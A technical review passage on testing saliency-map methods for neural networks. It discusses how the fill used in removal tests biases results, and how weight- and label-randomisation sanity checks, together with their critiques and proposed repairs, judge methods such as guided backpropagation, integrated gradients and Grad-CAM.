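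In these experiments, a transformer with blacked-out patches was less biased than the ResNet but more biased than a transformer with dropped patches. On medical images, Sridhar and colleagues found missingness bias in a vision transformer with a black fill. They correct it without changing the network, by replacing its output scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that masked images get the class the model gave the intact ones. This often left less bias than altering the transformer to ignore patches, although retraining did best on the brain scans.

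Such a correction should be used carefully in a removal test, because it is trained to restore the model's original answer even when the removed patches held the real evidence and the answer should change. It uses only the output scores, so it cannot distinguish a change caused by the hole itself from one caused by the loss of evidence.

### A fill made for one model

Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of saliency methods by deletion changed greatly with the choice of fill, on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They scored about 14,000 saliency maps for the ResNet-50 with 11 fills, including single colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of their frequencies. For the vision transformer, they tested 6,000 maps with nine fills.

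Insertion gave a more stable ranking on the ResNet, but perhaps for a bad reason. It starts from an image that is all fill, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike any the network had seen. A method could score well just by bringing the image closer to normal in a few steps. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not make the ranking stable.

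They then measured how far each fill lowered the network's output scores, to estimate how much information it removed. They also used the network's internal features to measure how far the altered image lay from the nearest training image. None of the existing fills did well on both measures, because those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data.

Besides these two requirements, they want a fill that favours no class, doesn't depend on the image and does depend on the model. The last may seem odd, but networks trained on different pictures have learned to treat different things as background. Their proposed fill is an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. They write an image as a sum of waves with strengths $r$ and positions $\varphi$, fix the strengths at the average for the dataset, and search for the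 positions:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to layer $\ell$. Fixing the waves' strengths keeps the result closer to a natural image.

This fill removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training images. But it is neutral only as a complete image, and a piece of it inside a photograph could still affect the output. These advantages also don't show that the new ranking of methods is correct, since nobody knows the right ranking for these networks.

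### Breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared fills on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve on 116 test scans. Lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Patches dropped from attention |
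|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention with gradients. With the black fill, all the methods scored about the same as random removal, but with dropped patches the two best methods scored far better. The black fill was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. This ensures that filling a black area still changes it, but it makes the holes very unfamiliar to the model, and confidence fell quickly wherever the holes were.

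Gradient attention rollout led Grad-CAM by 0.001 when the removed pixels were filled with black, and trailed it slightly when they were filled with the darkest value or with white. These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence that the fill changes which method ranks higher. The loss of any clear difference from random is a more serious effect of the fill.

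The amount removed also mattered. With dropped patches, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM tied at 0.336 over the whole curve, but over the first 30% they scored 0.110 and 0.117 respectively. The intervals overlap here too. Someone who cares only about the most highlighted areas might choose a different method from someone who uses the full ranking.

Grad-CAM explains one particular class, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class, so a test that tracks the confidence in one class favours Grad-CAM. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of random removal and worse than the 0.407 of plain attention from the last layer. They also switched to absolute gradients for the averaged maps, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole increase.

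## Randomising the model's weights or its training labels

A removal test changes the image, so its result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Randomisation tests avoid this problem by changing the model instead. A researcher computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. The weights hold everything the network learned from its training data, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned.

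Adebayo and colleagues proposed these tests in the same paper that compared saliency maps with an edge detector. Every saliency method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't change its maps. Some are harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every class score doesn't affect the prediction, so it shouldn't affect the map. But a method whose maps don't depend on the learned weights is useless for debugging, because it produces the same map for a working model and a broken one.

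### How the two tests work

The main version of the weight test works down through the network:

1. Compute the saliency maps of the trained network for a set of images.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the maps again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare the maps from each stage with the original ones.

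A second version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which shows more directly which layers a map depends on. The output layer is a good one to start with because it turns the network's features into class scores. Once its weights are random, the predictions are no better than chance, even though the layers below still compute the same features.

For the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a second network with the same architecture until it has memorised them. This network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance. The researcher then compares its maps on test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a map of a CT scan that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned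 diagnoses. Such a map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

### Measuring the change

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at the order in which the maps rank the $n$ pixels. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once on the maps' signed values and once on their absolute values, so that in the second case strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it counted the same.

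Structural similarity (SSIM) is closer to a visual comparison. It slides a small window over both maps and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each map within the window, $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The last measure divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, computes a histogram of edge directions in each cell, and correlates the histograms between the two maps.

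Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and noise with noise, to find out what a low score looks like. Nearly all the similarities were below 0.005 in magnitude. The largest was 0.078, between the edge histograms of two noise maps. A score well above that means the maps have something in common, but it could come from the image rather than the model.

### What changed and what didn't

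Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST's pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the small networks, which they trained to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels.

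Randomising the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. It barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation or from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Randomising single layers gave similar results. In one example, an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays had almost the same guided backpropagation map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

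An early version of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" stated that guided backpropagation's maps do not depend on the model's weights at all. Adebayo and colleagues corrected this in their code repository. Randomising the higher layers leaves the maps unchanged, but randomising the lower layers distorts them. The map from a fully randomised network still looks very much like the input image.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attribution values. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Viewers of an ordinary heatmap could easily miss this change, because such heatmaps often show only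 absolute values.

The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too, and reporting only SSIM could have led to a different verdict. Adebayo and colleagues say Grad-CAM passes, but its Inception v3 maps were among the least changed when measured by SSIM, close to those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep their SSIM high.

Shuffling the labels substantially changed the gradient and SmoothGrad maps, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, so the digit remained easy to recognise. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded these results.

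### The image in the map

A linear model shows why the absolute values can stay similar when the weights change completely. If $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return $w$, so replacing $w$ with random numbers turns both maps into noise.

Integrated gradients multiplies the weights by the difference between the image and the reference input:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

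The paper mistakenly gives $(x - x') \odot w/2$, because of an extra $\alpha$ inside the integral. The entries therefore add up to half of $f(x) - f(x')$, which violates completeness. This doesn't affect the argument, because halving every value leaves the ranking unchanged.

With a black reference input, the map is the image multiplied by the weights. If the weights are random, the map is a noisy copy of the image, with zeros wherever the image is black. Suppose half of the pixels are black, the other half are equally bright, and two models have unrelated random weights that are as often positive as negative. In both maps of absolute values, the black pixels tie for the lowest rank and the bright pixels fill the top half in random order. The rank correlation between the maps is 6/7, or about 0.86, even though their weights are unrelated. If the signs are kept, the bright pixels are randomly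 split between the two ends of the ranking and the correlation is zero.

This fits what Adebayo and colleagues saw on MNIST, where the background is black. They also multiplied an image by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when many of its pixels were zero. A high correlation between absolute values is therefore weak evidence that a method ignores the model. It may only mean that the image's structure appears in both maps, although in that case a person looking at the map still can't tell much about the model.

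### Why a random filter finds edges

The gradient doesn't contain the image as a factor, but it can still trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for the one-filter network described earlier. If $w$ is its 3 × 3 filter, the output is

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

A pixel away from the border feeds into nine units, one for each position of the filter that covers it. An active unit passes on the weight with which it multiplies that pixel, while an inactive unit passes on nothing. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 otherwise, the gradient is

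$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The brightness of the pixel appears only through the pattern of active units. A row of pixels and a filter with three weights, (2, −3, 2), are enough to see what follows. Here is the result where a dark area meets a bright one:

| | Dark | Dark | Dark | Bright | Bright | Bright | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
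| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is the same in the flat dark and flat bright areas because all their units are active. At the edge, one unit switches off and the gradient jumps. A different filter would give different gradient values, but they would usually still change at the edge.

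A filter does not do this if its weights all have the same sign. On an ordinary image, all-positive weights keep every unit active, so the gradient is the same everywhere, while all-negative weights turn every unit off. With nine random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens on average only once in 256 draws.

This derivation explains why maps of a random network can look meaningful, but not why guided backpropagation's maps change little under randomisation. The plain gradient also traces edges in this network, yet it passed the test on the larger networks.

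### Why guided backpropagation copies the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with one convolutional layer, one output layer and enough random filters. Take one patch of the image, $y$, and all the random filters that respond positively to it. Each of these filters points partly in the direction of $y$. Their other components are as likely to point one way as the other, so they cancel out in the average:

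$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w \mid w \cdot y > 0\,] \propto y$$

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds up these filters with only positive coefficients, and the sum is roughly a copy of the patch. Repeating this for every patch recovers the picture, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. The plain gradient adds up the same filters with both positive and negative coefficients, so the copies of the patch cancel too, leaving noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a fairly accurate copy when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and three colours.

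Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also ignore the top layers, but for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied rules that pass only positive relevance backwards. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. A two-unit example shows how quickly this can happen:

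$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and that of "dog" as (0, 1). After three such layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which look nearly the same when drawn as heatmaps. The output layer can then change little except the map's overall scale, which software normally removes before drawing the map. Sixt and colleagues applied one of these rules to a photograph of a cat and a dog and found almost identical maps for the two animals.

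They tested methods of this type on a small network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Of the tested methods that modify the backward calculation, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, remained sensitive to the later layers. The basic LRP rule is also sensitive to them, because it is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the weight test on VGG-16 and also found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants were insensitive to the weights in the higher layers. They then showed 54 people the predictions of dog-breed classifiers with gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps, and asked whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. Participants firmly rejected a classifier with a random output layer, but because its labels were wrong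 and rarely because of the maps. A map that passes the test doesn't necessarily help people notice a broken model.

The theory is still developing. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes an explanation of modified backpropagation methods that also covers guided backpropagation, whose calculation isn't a product of non-negative matrices. When weights were removed instead of randomised, the maps lost much of their content. The paper concludes that these methods are not inherently insensitive to the top layers, so how researchers alter the weights can affect the test's result.

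### Partial failures on apple leaves

The test often gives a gradual result instead of a clear pass or fail. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, ran it on 40 images of apple leaves and reported the average rank correlation with the original map at each stage:

| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (output layer) | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
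| Blocks 14–17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Blocks 10–13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Blocks 6–9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Grad-CAM still has a correlation of 0.39 when the classifier is random, which is not surprising because the grids of activations it adds up are unchanged at that stage and only their weights are random. SmoothGrad changed much less at first. According to the study, it partly fails because low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of its map.

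That goes a little too far. SmoothGrad's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when the next blocks were randomised, so its maps did depend on learned weights. But they were mostly insensitive to the last layers, which distinguish between the diseases, and that is still a serious weakness in a map meant to explain a diagnosis.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the weight test to the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They made maps for the object's class and for the position of its box, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each. They then randomised a growing share of the weights, starting from the last layers.

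Besides measuring SSIM, they judged maps for 15 detections by eye. They added or subtracted one point for each of six questions, such as whether the random detector's map looked like an edge drawing or had a different texture from the original. A method that scored on any question got an extra point, so the maximum was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated gradients (both versions) |
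|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. But part of the difference between detectors arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, and guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, which failed on classifiers, was therefore effectively not tested on this detector. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random, which kept the SSIM high.

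Padmanabhan and colleagues also give two different verdicts. In their results section, they write that all the methods pass the weight test because all the maps changed. In their conclusion, they write that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight test and the label test. They had set no threshold for passing, so the scores can't show which verdict is right about the weight test. The label test can't support the conclusion either, because they ran it only on a version of SSD. They trained that detector to find marine debris using random class labels and inaccurate boxes, and the maps from all four methods changed.

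### Weather forecasts

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, added the controls that most of these studies lack. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models, and its saliency maps show which parts of the recent weather influenced a forecast at a chosen place. The team tested maps for a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, including its forecasts of temperature and rainfall just after Hurricane Laura reached land in 2020. They randomised all the weights at once, repeated this with five random seeds, and made four comparisons:

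| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trained model and random model | Whether the map depends on the learned weights |
| Two random models | How similar maps are without any learning |
| Trained model and raw input | Whether the map copies the input |
| Random model and raw input | How much it copies the input without any learning |

Comparing the maps of two random models gives a baseline for the first result. A correlation of 0.3 between the maps of a trained model and a random one could be a sign of failure, or it could be what the architecture produces with any weights. Comparing the maps with the input image is a direct test for the problem in the linear example, where the map is mostly a copy of the image.

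Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, instead of Spearman's rank correlation. A forecast for one place depends mostly on the weather nearby, so nearly all of the map's about 4.8 million entries are close to zero. These entries would inflate the rank correlation, as black pixels do in an image. They also ranked the 166 input fields, such as temperature at a given height and time, by their share of the total absolute attribution, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation.

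For the hurricane forecasts, integrated gradients maps from the trained model always resembled those from a random model less than maps from two random models resembled each other. Training had therefore changthe maps more than redrawing the random weights would. The maps were also almost uncorrelated with the raw input. These results held for both 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 forecasts with especially large errors, and gradient times input did about as well.

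Lucatelli and colleagues contrast this with the poor reputation of integrated gradients from earlier randomisation tests. The difference is smaller than it seems, because their maps kept the signs of the attributions, and signed correlations also fell to zero in the 2018 study. Their ranking of fields, which uses absolute values, did resemble a ranking by input size. This follows from the linear formula, since a field far from its reference value gets a large attribution with almost any weights.

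To check whether the ranking reflected only size, they replaced each field in turn with its average and recorded how much the forecast changed. The attributions predicted these changes better than the size of the fields did. However, the averages were also the reference input for integrated gradients, so the test favoured that method.

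## Why the randomisation tests can mislead

The weather maps passed the weight randomisation test with the signs of their attributions kept. Keeping or dropping the signs can by itself determine whether integrated gradients passes. The result can also depend on the images, the similarity measure and the order in which researchers randomise the layers. Critics of the test agree that a map should depend on the model. They dispute whether similar maps before and after randomisation prove that it doesn't, and whether very different maps show that a method is good.

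### Signs and black pixels

In an early workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produce maps much like those of trained networks. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result, for integrated gradients on MNIST, to the paper's use of absolute values and its inclusion of black pixels in the comparison.

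Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and integrated gradients gives them all a value of zero when the reference input is black too. By the same arithmetic as in the half-black example, two maps from unrelated weights would then have a rank correlation of about 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly averaged three versions of the comparison over 50 digits:

| Comparison | Rank correlation after randomisation |
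|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, without the black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The middle figure stays above zero because both maps still contain the brightness of the digit's strokes. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors, the resulting maps had an average correlation of 0.424. Unrelated weights therefore score about 0.4 in this comparison, so a score of 0.4 doesn't count against the method.

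These corrections don't help someone who only looks at the heatmap. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some measures in the original experiments detected a change even when the maps looked very similar. As the layers became random, the sum of the attributions also approached zero. The heatmaps hide this because software stretches every map to full brightness before drawing it. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisation needed more work and did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy.

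### Two objects in one picture

An MNIST image is a digit on a black background, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network responds to it too. A faithful saliency map could mark the digit for both networks, so the similarity between the two maps may come from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the researcher tests it on. To isolate the effect of the model, they average over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image $x$:

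$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big]\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random model, and $E$ is the saliency map. In a second task, half the digits have their bottom half deleted, and a network is trained to recognise which images are incomplete. If the two tasks are equally common, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from ordinary MNIST as from the second task, so the tasks get weights of ⅔ and ⅓. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly differ between the trained and random models on the ordinary task, but they differ clearly on the second, so the average effect is not zero.

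Another experiment used images with two objects, some containing a digit and a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. On the same image, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

The experiment with photographs used ten ImageNet classes, split into two groups of five. Each input showed one picture from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. After a ResNet-18 was trained on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, both methods marked only the espresso. They marked both pictures on a random network and on one without the extra training.

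These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but they don't refute the finding that its maps barely change when the top layers of an ordinary classifier are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, so differences in the lower layers could have produced the change, and they showed example maps without similarity scores. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation may still produce nearly the same map for a classifier with a broken output layer. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both passed on their tasks.

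### From images to text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the weight test on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had trained to label sentences as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients both in its usual form and without the final multiplication by $x - x'$.

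On images, the multiplication kept the structure of the photograph visible in the maps after randomisation. When the team left it out, the maps looked random once the top three layers were randomised, and their SSIM was about half as high. Other methods that leave the gradient calculation unaltered also changed under randomisation without the multiplication.

On text, the maps changed with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, and its score is the sum over that list:

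$$E_{\text{word}} = \sum_k (x_k - x'_k)\, \bar g_k$$

where $\bar g_k$ is the average gradient for number $k$ along the line from the reference input. When the gradients are random, positive and negative terms tend to cancel, and the sign of the sum is random too. The multiplier can still affect the typical size of a word's score, but it has no visible outline to copy.

The study concludes that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images, but its main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so the scores are not directly comparable. When the team used rank correlation for both, the median fell close to zero for images and text alike, even with the multiplication. The difference between images and text therefore depends partly on the measure. The study also tested only one image model and one text model. Comparing maps with and without the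 multiplication, as the study advises, is still an easy way to find out how much of a heatmap comes from the picture.

### A disagreement with occlusion

A large change under randomisation does not necessarily mean that a method is faithful. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the methods that changed most did poorly in a removal test. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy.

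Randomising the networks from the top changed the guided backpropagation and LRP maps only a little. But guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better in the removal test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

A similar result for guided backpropagation appears in *Hidden Monotonicity*, in which Zimmermann and Loho (2026) propose new saliency methods. Their main comparison covers faithfulness, localisation and robustness but has no randomisation test. They removed pixels in the order given by each map, filled them with the image's mean colour, and measured the area over the curve for the first 20%. Higher is better:

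| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2.30 | 1.85 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.07 |

Zimmermann and Loho gave guided backpropagation some advantage on VGG-16 by using 50 other photographs to choose the layer at which to compute its maps. They did not do this for integrated gradients.

These results don't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful. Its maps tend to copy the detail in a picture, and blurring changes detailed regions much more than plain ones, so an edge map might do well in Binder and colleagues' removal test without using the model at all. Neither study included an edge map. Binder and colleagues accept that removal tests are imperfect, but they also give two reasons why the weight test can rank methods wrongly: it favours noisy maps, and it requires more change than a faithful map should show.

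### Why noise scores so well

The part of SSIM that compares the patterns in two maps is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

The other part compares their average brightness, and its size is never more than 1. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and variances and a covariance that isn't negative, the size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ is zero. It is then at most

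$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

Suppose both maps have a variance of 0.04 and $c_2$ is 0.0009. If the covariance drops from 0.02 to zero, the pattern term drops from 0.51 to 0.01. Random noise has zero covariance with any map on average, so a method that drew a new random map every time would get almost the best possible score.

Changing the measure doesn't solve this. Unrelated rankings have a rank correlation of zero, which is also the best score if negative correlations are ruled out. Binder and colleagues proved a similar result for the mean squared difference between normalised maps. Without negative covariance, this difference is at most about 2 when the maps' means are near zero. The gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2 in their experiments.

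Noise can help a saliency map pass a randomisation test even when the map also contains signal. Suppose each map is the sum of an informative signal and independent noise with four times the signal's variance. If randomising the model leaves the signal unchanged, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is still only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, which would count as a large change in the test.

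Gradients of deep ReLU networks can behave like noise because they vary sharply from one input to the next. Computing the gradient twice on the same network and input still gives the same map, so the irregular pattern comes from the weights. If the map changes when the weights are randomised, the method depends on the model. But low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation can't show that the part that changed is very informative about the prediction.

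### Trained layers under a random top

In the usual test, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last stages. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomised network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the trained part and $g$ the random part above it. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map has to give that pixel zero both before and after the randomisation. If the trained layers ignored half of the pixels and the random layers scrambled the ranking of the rest, the rank correlation of the absolute values would still be about 0.86, as in the half-black image. A method could lower that correlation by putting noise on the ignored pixels, but this would make its map less faithful.

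They illustrated this with a VGG-16 that kept its trained weights up to layer 12. When the layers above were randomised in five different ways, the LRP maps still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, while a lake, grass and plain skin remained unimportant. These plain areas were already unimportant in an LRP map of layer 12's activations. LRP is one of the methods in dispute, so these maps can't establish how much of a photograph the trained layers ignore, though the argument about pixels that $\phi$ ignores doesn't depend on LRP. Measuring how layer 12 responds when the lake is covered would be a more independent check.

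Strong activations also tend to stay important. Take a unit with random weights that receives two groups of activations, where everything in the strong group $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as anything in the weak group $S$. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

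For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6%, or about 12% if the weak group has four times as many members. The regions that activate the trained layers most strongly will therefore usually dominate the random unit's output too. Binder and colleagues prove this only for a single unit, but they report that the maps of whole networks fit the same pattern.

Skip connections preserve even more. A ResNet copies activations past some of its layers, so randomising one layer affects only part of the signal. To a first approximation,

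$$f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomised weights and $B$ is the part that bypasses them. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising one late layer remained clearly correlated. LRP maps hardly changed either. The share of relevance that passed through the randomised layer changed a lot, but the larger share on the skip connection did not. A map that changed completely would have been wrong about this network.

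This defence is much weaker when the output layer is random, because no skip connection goes around it. A faithful map might still mark the bird, since a network can give wrong answers while relying on the same pixels. But the signs in the map should often change, because random output weights are as likely to turn a feature into evidence against a class as into evidence for it. A method that gives nearly the same map for every class, whatever the output layer, can't show this change.

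Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation affects the maps. They advise against using the similarity score to rank methods that pass.

### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and examined them at greater length in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One reduces the noise before comparing the maps:

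1. Make $N$ copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy and average the maps.
3. Do the same for the randomised network.
4. Compute the SSIM of the two averages.

In symbols, with $x_n$ for the noisy copies and $\hat f$ for the randomised network,

$$q = \text{SSIM}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x_n; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x_n; \hat f)\right)$$

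They recommend 50 copies, because using more changed the results little. They also randomise from the bottom up, so that the trained lower layers can't keep passing on the same features.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected guided backpropagation. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient-based methods look better on the test than they should have. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine tenths of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes doesn't explain most of it. Averaging also changes what the test measures, because a plain gradient averaged over noisy copies of an image is SmoothGrad.

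The order in which the team randomised the layers mattered more for guided backpropagation. Accuracy fell to about 0.1% once they had randomised a single layer, whether they started at the top or the bottom. But every method's maps changed more when they started at the bottom, including those of guided backpropagation, which had hardly changed when they started at the top. The ranking of the methods differed only slightly between the two orders.

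Randomising from the bottom layer up avoids leaving trained features intact below randomised top layers. It is also an easier test to pass, because scrambling the first layers disrupts everything above them. This test can't show whether a map depends on the top layers, which was the original worry about guided backpropagation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test in both directions. Its maps lost their structure after the first randomised layer in both cases, which is better evidence than a result from one direction alone.

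The other repair, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. ("MPRT" stands for model parameter randomisation test, the weight test's usual name in this literature.) It sorts a map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$:

$$\xi(E) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It then randomises the whole network and measures the relative increase:

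$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat E) - \xi(E)}{\xi(E)}$$

where $\hat E$ is the random network's map. With only four bins, a map with 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's map fills the bins equally, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to score above zero, because a random network's output is less certain and its map should be less orderly.

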